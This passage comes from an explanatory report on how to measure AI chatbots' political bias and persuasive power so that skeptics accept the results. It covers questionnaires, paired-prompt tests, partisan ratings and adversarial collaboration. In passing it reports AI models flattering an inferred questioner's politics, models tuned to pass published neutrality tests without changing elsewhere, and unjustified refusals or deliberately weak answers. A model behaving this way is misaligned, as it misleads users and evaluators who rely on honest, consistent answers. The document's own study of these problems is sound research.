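| Audience | Paid volunteers | Paid volunteers, and voters who received an ordinary unpaid invitation |
| Instructions to the chatbot | The researchers' own | Let each side write a version, and test both |

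The cost comparison will probably matter most to campaigns. Chatbots could do worse than advertisements on cost even if they persuaded everyone they talked to, because a campaign can show an advertisement to people who would never agree to chat.

Who runs the studies can also affect whether skeptics believe them. Hackenburg, Hewitt, Summerfield and Tappin worked on all three of the large British projects described here, and Lin and Rand worked on one of them and on the *Nature* paper. This overlap is not improper, and Chen and colleagues at Yale have independently found large effects. But none of these teams appears to have included a prominent skeptic. Simon, Altay or someone who makes political advertisements for a living would be an obvious choice.

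The joint team would also need to decide who can read the conversations. The data behind *AI out-persuades expert humans* are public, but the transcripts are not, except for 24 examples. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, withholds the rest because they contain personal information and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Both reasons are sound, but an arbiter could hold the transcripts and let a few people from each side read them under supervision.

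## Measuring whether a model is politically biased

People who argue about political bias disagree about what an unbiased answer is. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should tax carbon emissions. It could give both sides' arguments equal space, take the average voter's position, follow what most economists conclude, or write something that supporters and opponents of the tax would both approve of. There is a case for calling each of these neutral, but they can produce four different answers. A researcher who chooses a measure of bias is therefore also taking a position on what counts as neutral.

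### Political questionnaires

Early studies gave models the quizzes that people take to find out where they stand politically. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and models usually scored as left-wing and libertarian on it. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, gave such quizzes to seven chatbots after President Trump returned to office and found that all but Grok had hardly changed in response to the new political climate.

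Making a model choose from fixed options affects its answers, and ordinary users rarely ask questions that way. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models answered differently when they could reply freely, and that rewording the instruction to choose changed what they chose. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight small models in 14 languages, varying the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing, language and format all moved the scores considerably.

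The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. With no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14% to 43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it less, to 85% to 93%.

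Törnberg and Schimmel think the models infer that anyone who gives them a questionnaire is a left-leaning academic, and tailor their answers to that person. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Another explanation is that the models mistake the asker's stated identity for an instruction, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is close to telling the model to answer as a conservative Republican. Answers shifted in the same direction, but less, when the asker claimed to work for a conservative think tank.

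In real accounts, the effect of the user's politics seems to be much weaker. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton, describes an audit of 160 Americans' ChatGPT accounts just before the November midterms. The audit ran the same questions through each account with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

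The Princeton team also found that ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Yet the design studio Convovo had just reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers about midterm races, while Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. Convovo had told the models to name one candidate without hedging and had used the interface for software developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The two findings are compatible because a forced choice can expose a preference that users almost never see. A skeptic may reasonably worry that this preference affects answers in less obvious ways, but reporting the 97% as what ChatGPT tells voters is misleading.

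### The same request from both sides

In a *paired prompt* test, researchers give a model matching prompts from opposite sides of a political issue, such as requests for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and an essay opposing them, and compare the responses. The test measures whether the model treats both sides alike, so nobody has to decide which policy is right.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 American political topics. Anthropic's staff built the set, and its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, deciding whether one answer in each pair was better or both were about equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

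Anthropic didn't rank its own models first, which helps its credibility, and it published the prompts and the grader's instructions. But the comparison with GPT-5 was uneven because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which tells them to be even-handed, and GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can make an appreciable difference. Most people also want to know which side got the better answer in the pairs that weren't rated even-handed, and the headline score doesn't show this.

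To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the answers, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two graders that each called 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Anthropic's technical notes for the test, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The biggest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

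A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a similar test. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. Its GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- inflaming it
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
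- refusing without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. This could mean that the models are more easily biased by liberal questions, or that OpenAI's staff wrote angrier questions for the liberal side.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias. Those answers include many that have nothing to do with politics, such as recipes and computer code, so a skeptic would want the figure for political answers alone. If one answer in 100 concerns politics, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased, and if one in 1,000 does, up to 10% could be.

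In both tests, one company decided what counts as bias, wrote the questions and supplied the grader, so the sponsor directly influenced how bias was measured. Independent testers using the same method would still count some accurate answers as biased, because if the evidence on a question favours one side, an accurate model will write a better-supported essay for that side.

### Unequal refusals and unequal errors

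Refusals are easy to count and understand. In early 2023 ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. Brookings reported at the time that the difference disappeared within weeks, so a published finding about refusals may already be out of date.

Researchers cannot tell from a model's total refusal rate whether it is biased. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Llama 4 refused 9%, averaged over both halves of each pair of opposing requests. A model that refuses 5% overall might refuse 5% of each side's requests, or 10% of one side's and none of the other's. Researchers should publish the rate for each side and have people from both sides check whether the refused requests were equally reasonable. They should also check for half-hearted compliance, because a model can write a weak essay instead of refusing.

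Unequal factual errors should be the least controversial measure of bias, since a wrong date is wrong whatever the reader's politics. A team could ask the model about 50 facts awkward for Democrats and 50 awkward for Republicans, then compare the error rates. Choosing the facts is difficult because a conservative and a liberal would write very different lists. The accuracy ratings in the study of Harris and Trump chatbots showed how easily a checker can treat a one-sided argument as a factual error.

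Errors in classifying other people's politics are harder to interpret. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models label news articles. The models missed most extreme content of both kinds, correctly identifying 19.2% of "Far Left" content and only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. They also often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. Overusing left-leaning labels would produce both the gap and the mislabelled neutral articles, so the gap is not clear evidence of a blind spot for right-wing extremism.

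### Ratings by people of both parties

Researchers can ask the public whether a model is biased instead of defining bias themselves. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics. They showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views.

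*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence than any quiz score, because Democrats had no obvious motive to report a left-leaning slant. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. xAI's models came second, despite Elon Musk's campaign against "woke" AI. The perceived slant varied by question, with nearly all the models rated as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

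Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived. OpenAI responded by stressing its goals. The researchers replied, in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they had studied how users perceive the models, not what the companies intend.

Perception has an obvious drawback as a measure, which Hall concedes: an accurate answer can seem slanted and a neutral-sounding one can be wrong. The team reduced the problem by asking mostly about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. In Andrew Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture*, an essay about a later round of the study, he also reports that AI graders often disagree with the public about which answers are slanted. That is a serious problem for Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes the Llama models.)

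Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people whether they approved of an answer as well as whether it was biased. Suppose a model could give three answers about abortion:

| Answer | Approval among people who want it legal | Approval among people who want it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 68% | 66% |
| C (a refusal) | 40% | 40% |

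Both sides approve of answer C equally, but both prefer answer B. Stray and colleagues first discard any answer if another has more approval from one side and at least as much from the other, which removes C. They define the neutral answer as the remaining one with the most even approval, which is B. Under this definition, a model can't become neutral by refusing to discuss politics.

The researchers tested five models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, on 20 divisive issues, using 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. The 7,434 American participants did not know which model had written an answer. The researchers grouped participants by their position on each issue instead of by party, so a Republican who supports legal abortion counted on the "legal" side. The default answers of every model except Grok got more approval from the liberal side. Grok leaned liberal on some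 issues and conservative on others.

The results were more hopeful for answers that gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than five percentage points on average, and was less than ten points below their approval of answers that simply took their own side. So people who disagree about abortion or guns can often agree about what makes a good answer. But each answer had only about 19 raters, so the study is much better for comparing models than for judging any one answer. It also left out purely factual questions, where approval would be a poor guide.

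### Why the results conflict

Grok was one of the most left-leaning models in one study and overwhelmingly Republican in another, partly because xAI kept releasing new versions and partly because the tests required different things of the model.

In one widely read test, The Washington Post put Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions to the leading models and told them to answer in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then judged whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

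Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the result. The word limit probably made one-sided answers more common, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words. The scoring was also questionable. On a question about whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, every model except Gemini lost marks for balance for not arguing in favour.

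*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) compared roughly 148,000 analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, written by six models on 107 issues, with the positions of Sweden's parties. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. The sixth, Grok, stood out on migration, crime and gender.

| What the models had to do | Who or what decided the result | OpenAI's model | Grok |
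|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions on 30 American topics (2025) | 10,007 Americans | Most left-leaning | Second most left-leaning |
| Write for both sides (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Even-handed in 89% of pairs | Even-handed in 96% of pairs |
| Answer questions adapted from Reddit (2026) | 7,434 Americans | More approval from liberals | No overall liberal lean |
| Answer in 30 words (June 2026) | A reporter | Left-leaning arguments only, 80% of the time | More often left-only than right-only |
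| Write about Swedish issues (autumn 2026) | Comparison with the parties | Mostly neutral | Away from the middle on three subjects |
| Name one midterm candidate (October 2026) | The candidate's party | 97% Democratic | 92% Republican |

The American studies all find that OpenAI's default answers lean left, but they differ on how far. The Swedish result doesn't contradict them, because Sweden's political center differs from America's. For Grok, the only safe conclusion is that a result for one version and one kind of request can't be assumed to hold for another.

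### One set of ratings, three verdicts

Even when both sides accept the questions and the raters, they can reach different verdicts from the same ratings. In this invented example, 700 Democrats and 300 Republicans rate 100 of a model's answers as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. For simplicity, members of the same party rate each answer the same way.

| Number of answers | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating |
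|---|---|---|
| 20 | Left | Left |
| 5 | Right | Right |
| 15 | Neutral | Neutral |
| 45 | Right | Neutral |
| 15 | Neutral | Left |

A rating of left counts as −1, neutral as 0 and right as +1. The Democrats rate 20 answers as left-leaning and 50 as right-leaning, so their average is (50 − 20) ÷ 100 = +0.30. The Republicans rate 35 as left-leaning and 5 as right-leaning, for an average of −0.30.

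The **average across all 1,000 people** is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.30) = +0.12, so the model leans right. With **equal weight for each party**, the average is 0, so the model is neutral. **Counting only answers on which majorities of both parties agree** leaves 40, of which 20 lean left and five lean right, so the model leans left.

The simple average is the worst of the three because it depends on who joined the panel. With 700 Republicans and 300 Democrats, it would be −0.12. Equal weighting fixes that, but raters can shift the result by exaggerating. If Democrats called every answer right-leaning, their average would rise to +1 and the overall result to +0.35.

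The agreement rule is the hardest for a skeptic to dismiss, because most raters from their own party support every rating that counts. It also exposes exaggeration, since the number of agreed answers would drop from 40 to five if Democrats called everything right-leaning. However, it ignores 60 answers, including all those the parties disagree about. A team should name one rule as primary before collecting ratings and publish the results under all three. If the verdicts differ, the parties' disagreement is the main finding.

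### "Neutrality is impossible"

Many scholars think the search for a neutral model is mistaken, because a middle position is still a position and giving both sides equal space tends to help whichever is already stronger. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and she worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Balance can also lead to absurd answers, as when Google's Gemini declined in February 2024 to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. Hall uses this example to show that neutrality and truth are different goals.

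Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) accepts that true neutrality is impossible but describes eight ways to approximate it. Neutrality is a matter of degree, like a referee's fairness. Stray and colleagues reply that the practical purpose of neutrality is to maintain the trust of people who disagree. They want some models that both sides trust, though they don't want every model to be neutral. Researchers can measure whether both sides trust a model.

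The critics are right about any claim that a model is "neutral" that doesn't specify how neutrality was measured. Their argument is much weaker against narrower findings. If a model writes campaign speeches for one party and refuses to write them for the other, it treats the parties differently, and showing this doesn't require a theory of perfect neutrality. A critic can still argue that the difference is justified, but that is a dispute about values and doesn't change the measurement.

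Another option Hall mentions is letting companies offer models with openly different politics. This would avoid imposing one set of values on everyone, but people might choose the model that matches what they already believe. Someone would still have to check that a model advertised as conservative is conservative. The right-wing site Gab says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, but in the Washington Post test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

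### The order on "woke AI"

The US government has adopted its own definition. President Trump's order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas. The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. It does not directly regulate what companies offer the public.

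The order did not explain how to measure any of this. Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the government would require companies that sell AI to agencies to measure political bias. There is little public evidence of how strictly agencies have applied the rule since then, or of any contract lost because of it.

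The order has affected research anyway. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's test in the context of the administration's campaign, and Stray and colleagues say that companies have responded to the order by tuning their models to do well on neutrality tests. A model can learn to pass a published test without changing how it behaves elsewhere, so independent researchers should keep some of their test questions secret until they have used them.

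An official definition also makes findings look partisan. If a study uses the order's wording and finds that a model leans left, Democrats can say the researchers adopted the president's idea of bias, and if it uses a different definition and finds no bias, Republicans can say it avoided the question. The safest course is to report the model's result under the official standard as one of several, and to base the main conclusion on a measure that both sides chose.

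### What an accusation of bias does

Accusations of bias can make a model less persuasive even when the model hasn't changed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works or that tax cuts pay for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds over three rounds of messages.

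Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

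People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The strongest warning included a photograph that made it more like a political attack than a research finding, but a milder warning without the photograph still cut persuasion by 23%.

This gives researchers a reason to be precise. A headline that a chatbot "is biased" may make people resist the chatbot even on subjects where it is right. People who fear AI persuasion may welcome that resistance, but it also leaves mistaken beliefs uncorrected.

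Hiding the models' names from raters helps keep their expectations from influencing the ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports that users' ratings reflect what they expected of a model more than how it performed. Someone who has heard for a year that ChatGPT is woke, or that Grok is right-wing, will probably find that bias when rating the model's answers.

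### A test both sides could accept

The details of this example are invented, but they follow the procedure for joint studies described earlier. Before seeing any model's answers, a conservative critic and a liberal critic each write 100 questions, half of the scoring rules, and a prediction for each model. Each may remove ten of the other's questions, and the arbiter publishes the removed questions.

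The two critics then sort the questions together. A question counts as factual if both write down the same correct answer, and as a question of values if both agree that facts alone can't settle it. The rest go on a list of disputed facts. Without that list, either critic could get an inconvenient fact classed as a matter of opinion by refusing to agree on the answer.

| Kind of question | How to score the answers |
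|---|---|
| Agreed facts | Right or wrong, with error rates for each critic's questions |
| Values | Ratings by equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, with independents reported separately |
| Disputed facts | Scored twice, once by each critic's answer, and kept out of the main result |

The arbiter puts the questions to each model through the ordinary app, using new accounts with no memory, and removes anything from the answers that identifies the model. At the end, raters guess which model they read, to test whether the blinding worked. The primary outcome for the values questions could be the agreement rule, which takes the share of answers that majorities of both parties call left-leaning and subtracts the share they call right-leaning. In the invented example, that would be 20% − 5%, or 15 points to the left.

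The team should also report the result separately for each critic's questions. If a model leans left on the conservative's questions and right on the liberal's, it may be resisting each question's slant. If it leans left on both sets, the liberal can't blame the conservative's wording. The team should publish every answer on which the parties disagreed, so readers can judge for themselves.

The cost of collecting ratings would be manageable. If all 200 questions were about values, testing five models with 100 raters from each party per answer would take 200,000 ratings (200 questions × 5 models × 200 raters), only slightly more than Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected. With 100 raters per party, the margin of error on a party's verdict is about ten points, so the team should treat narrow majorities as ties.

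No published study appears to have done all this. Stray and colleagues came closest, because they hid the models' names, kept to questions of values and gave both sides of each issue equal importance. But they chose the questions and the definition of neutrality themselves. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall partly avoided this by using some questions that members of the public had suggested. Good candidates for the two critics would be someone who helped write the July 2025 order and someone who has publicly opposed it.

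## Reporting the result, and finding out whether skeptics accept it

Most skeptics will first meet a finding in a summary or a news story, and many will read nothing else. Both sides therefore need to be willing to defend the opening sentences. If the invented voting study found a shift of 3 points, its summary could begin:

> Ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for candidate A raised the share of registered voters who intended to vote for A by 3.0 percentage points a week later (95% interval 2.1 to 3.9), compared with talking to the same chatbot about cooking. Both sides had agreed that an effect above 2 points would matter. The participants were paid, and we did not measure how they voted.

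The summary gives the primary outcome, its interval, the agreed threshold and the main limits. Secondary outcomes and subgroups come later, however striking they are. If a result looks alarming as a ratio but small as a difference, as a doubling would have in the biology trial, the summary should give both the ratio and the difference.

### The rest of the report

The log of changes to the plan belongs in the paper's main text, because few readers open a supplement. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that self-criticism raised researchers' credibility with the public, which may reassure teams that fear a list of changes will make them look careless.

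Each side then writes and signs its own interpretation of perhaps 500 words, saying which findings it accepts and what it thinks they imply. The proponent might write that a 3-point effect could decide a close race. The skeptic might accept the 3-point effect but doubt that voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for ten minutes without being paid. Readers can see that the remaining dispute is about how many voters the chatbot would reach.

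Both sides should also sign a statement of what would overturn the conclusion:

> We would withdraw this conclusion if a repeat of the study, at least as large and with the same model and outcome measure, gave an interval entirely below 2 points, or if an outside check found that the two groups differed before the conversation.

A smaller effect with a different model would limit the conclusion without overturning it, and the statement should say so.

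Policy recommendations should stay out of the results. In an experiment reported in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, some people read quotes from a scientist who claimed to have proved a policy right. Others read quotes from one who offered the policy as an option and admitted the limits of one discipline's view. The second style reduced the political divide in trust, mainly by raising trust among the people whose politics the advice challenged most.

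The data and code should be published on the same day as the result, with one file that reproduces the headline number. Breznau and Borjas credit open data for their collaboration, because Borjas could test his suspicion about the immigration study only after the original team had posted its files. Open data also later let Auspurg and Brüderl challenge Breznau and Borjas's paper. Teams should expect such challenges, since allowing them is a large part of the reason to post data.

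### When details are dangerous or private

Some studies can't release everything. The transcripts of a biology trial may contain advice that would help an attacker, and the transcripts of a persuasion study may reveal who the participants are. The two sides should agree on rules for removing such material before anyone knows the result:

The team may withhold laboratory steps, chatbot answers and personal details that would help someone cause serious harm or identify a participant, but it must report group sizes, results, exclusions and changes to the plan. It will label each gap with its length and the reason for it.

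Someone outside the team then needs to read the full version. One reviewer is enough if both sides trust that person. Otherwise, each side can nominate a reviewer, and the two can publish separate statements answering the same questions: whether they could reproduce the main numbers, whether the labels accurately describe the missing material, and whether anything withheld weakens the conclusion. The last question matters most, and a "no" from a known critic is far more credible than the team's own assurance.

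Private data can identify people even without names. Only nine of the 153 people in the biology trial finished the core tasks, so a file listing each person's age, degree and progress might identify some of them to their colleagues. The team could instead publish counts for each task, along with *synthetic data*, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones. Outsiders can test their code on the synthetic data, then ask the reviewer to run it on the real data.

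Even good reviewers don't fully replace open files. Outsiders discovered the missing plan in the Protzko case and the gap in Facebook's data, and nobody could have known beforehand to ask them. The report should therefore separate conclusions that anyone can check from those that rest on the reviewers' word. In a biology trial, anyone could check the success rates, while a claim about how accurate the chatbots' advice was might have to rest on the reviewers' word.

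### How people read unwelcome evidence

A famous experiment suggests none of this will help. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) selected 48 Stanford students, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The experimenters varied which study used which method, so the better method didn't always support the same side.

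Guess and Coppock (2020) set out the results in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.1 points higher for how well it was conducted, while opponents rated the other study 1.8 points higher. The same evidence apparently moved the two groups' views further apart, with supporters reporting a shift of 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against.

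The first finding has held up well. When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with 118 people, both sides preferred the study that matched their view, supporters by 3.2 points and opponents by 2.8. Effort may be part of the reason, since Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them and end up judging them weaker.

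The second finding has not held up as well. It relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's answers before and after has found the camps moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent.

The original design also had no control group, because everyone read one study from each side. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned nearly 700 people different mixes of reports that supported deterrence, opposed it or did neither. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, and each report in favour raised liberals' belief by 0.30. People can apparently rate an unwelcome study poorly and still move towards its conclusion.

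Support for the death penalty itself barely moved. Each unwelcome report lowered conservatives' support by 0.26 points and raised liberals' by 0.01. That makes sense if people support or oppose executions for reasons other than deterrence. Policy preferences did change on the minimum wage. Videos arguing against a rise lowered Democrats' preferred minimum wage by about $1.38 an hour, and videos arguing for one raised Republicans' by about $0.80.

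These results are encouraging for anyone running a contested study, but they have limits. Participants answered within minutes of reading, nobody from their own side was telling them to dismiss the evidence, and few of them had a public position to defend.

### Whether good methods raise trust

In a 2019 survey of 1,253 US adults reported in *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, 68% said that when deciding whether to believe a finding, it matters whether scientists share their data and methods. Experiments have mostly found that openness has weaker effects than these answers suggest.

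*Trust in Science* reports experiments, first published in 2020, in which Wingen told online participants about a project that had repeated 100 psychology studies. Some participants read that 39 of the studies had replicated, and others read that 83 had. The first group trusted psychology less by about half a standard deviation, so a random person from that group would trust it less than a random person from the second about 63 times in 100. Another group read about the 39 and then about preregistration, open data and other reforms. Their trust was only 0.11 standard deviations higher than that of people who read about the 39 alone (95% interval −0.18 to 0.39). In a later experiment, even an invented report that replication rates had since risen to 83% did not significantly restore trust.

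The most direct recent test is *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026). Four groups of about 90 people, two with doctorates and two without, first read a glossary of technical terms and passed a test on it. They then read fictional criminal cases in which the defence cited a study of memory, and rated their confidence in the study from 0 to 100.

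| Feature of the study | People with doctorates | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 participants rather than 10 | 69.9 against 43.1 | 68.4 against 52.5 |
| Preregistered rather than no information | 57.9 against 55.0 (inconclusive) | 60.5 against 60.4 |
| A replication rather than a first study | 62.1 against 57.2 | No difference |

None of these features reliably changed how guilty people thought the defendant was, even when they changed confidence in the research.

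Other results are mixed. Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020) tested 209 academics in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* and got an ambiguous result. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) found that badges for open practices raised trust among student teachers and social scientists, but did not find that the public trusted a study with badges more than one that never mentioned them. SIPS's *Trust in (open) science* (2025) reports that open practices did not raise the trust of 276 people in Austria, even after a short introduction to those practices. But the review *The societal impact of Open Science* describes experiments by Song and colleagues in which Americans rated open research and the people who did it as more credible.

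There is even less evidence about large joint projects. In *Classical and metascience studies in the media*, Waldauf, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2026) set out to compare public trust in a study run by many laboratories and one run by a single team. They predict that people will trust the many-laboratory study more, and want to know how much of the difference comes from its larger sample.

None of this is a reason to skip preregistration, but a team should not expect to win over the public by calling a study "preregistered". These experiments are also mostly about trust in psychology, so we can learn little from them about people with a political reason to reject a finding.

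### Whether it matters who signs

Readers care about researchers' politics. *Public perception of scientists* asked Americans to choose between imaginary scientists for a local advisory role, whose field, employer, party and other features were varied at random. People preferred politically neutral scientists overall. Republicans also leaned towards scientists from their own party, while Democrats liked independents slightly better than fellow Democrats.

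Featuring a conservative scientist may not be enough to win over conservatives. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a registered report with 7,800 participants, found that liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did. It also tested five messages meant to raise conservatives' trust. One featured conservative scientists and another described prominent conservatives who trust science, according to PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*. None of the five measurably raised trust. But these messages were about scientists in general, and a skeptic might respond differently to an ally who signs an unwelcome result.

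Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing that in *Values in environmental research*. They told 494 Americans about a fictional scientist who had concluded that BPA, a chemical in plastics, either was or wasn't harmful. Some also read that the scientist put either economic growth or public health first. Participants then rated the scientist's competence, honesty and credibility on a seven-point scale.

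The relevant readers are those who probably found the conclusion unwelcome. Among readers who put public health first, a scientist who called BPA harmless scored 1.16 points lower if they were pro-growth than if they stated no values, but only 0.04 points lower if they were pro-health. A scientist who shared these readers' values but reached an unexpected conclusion therefore did much better than one with opposing values, but no better than one who stated none. Among readers who put growth first and read that BPA was harmful, the advantage of sharing their values was only about a third of a point, which could easily be chance. Each version had roughly 50 readers in the first group and 30 in the second, and a further experiment in which the scientist recommended a policy gave weaker support.

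The closest evidence on mixed teams comes from journalism. In two experiments described in PsyPost's *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds*, people distrusted newsrooms dominated by the other side, but trusted a balanced newsroom as much as one dominated by their own. If research teams work the same way, adding an opponent would raise trust among people on the opponent's side without lowering it among the original team's side. But balance describes a newsroom as a whole, whereas someone who dislikes a particular research result can always decide that the opponent who signed it was a weak one.

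### The claim that joint studies repair trust

The Adversarial Collaboration Project calls the collegiality and transparency of such studies "essential to re-establishing trust in the behavioral sciences". American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) also presents adversarial collaborations as a way to help repair trust in science.

Joint studies can make a field more credible to skeptics only if they are better or fairer than ordinary studies, readers notice who ran them, skeptics believe the results more for that reason, and the gain spreads from one paper to the whole field. There is some evidence that joint studies are better or fairer, mostly from the collaborators' own opinions. The other conditions are almost untested. Isch and colleagues, who favour the method, write that its promise remains "almost entirely theoretical". They surveyed people who had taken part in joint studies,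 not people who had read the results.

As of early December 2026, it is hard to find any experiment that shows skeptics the same result from a joint team and from a like-minded one. It is plausible that skeptics would find the joint team more convincing, and the newsroom experiments fit that idea, but a team would be guessing if it told a funder that opponents' signatures will persuade the public.

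### Measuring acceptance

A team can find out for itself at little cost. Before the study starts, the arbiter lists people who have publicly doubted the claim and invites them to answer three questions:

- **Method:** Is this a fair test of whether the chatbot shifts voting intentions?
- **Result:** Was the effect on these participants above 2 points?
- **Policy:** Should the law restrict chatbots that argue for candidates?

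Before there is a result, the skeptics read the plan, answer the method question, and predict the answer to the result question. They answer all three questions again after reading the report. In this invented example, the arbiter invites 40 skeptics, and 30 reply both times.

| Number answering yes | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Method | 24 | 18 |
| Result | 3 | 15 |
| Policy | 10 | 11 |

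After seeing an answer they disliked, six fewer people thought the method was fair, which is the bias that Lord and colleagues found. But 12 more people accepted the result, which is 40% of the 30 who replied, or 30% of the 40 invited if the ten who didn't reply are counted as unchanged. If the team had asked only whether the study was good, it would have seemed to backfire. Opinions on the law hardly changed, and the team should not count that as a failure.

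The named skeptics are the people whose views matter most, but without a control group, the team can't tell whether the study or something in the news changed their minds. The team can add 2,400 ordinary readers who doubt that chatbots persuade, and randomly divide them into three groups of 800. The first reads nothing about the study. The second reads a summary that doesn't mention who designed it. The third reads the same summary with two extra sentences explaining that opponents designed the study together and that both sides signed the result. Both summaries are true, and the team can explain the difference afterwards.

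| Share answering yes | No summary | Ordinary summary | Joint summary | Joint minus ordinary (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | – | 47% | 58% | 11 points (6 to 16) |
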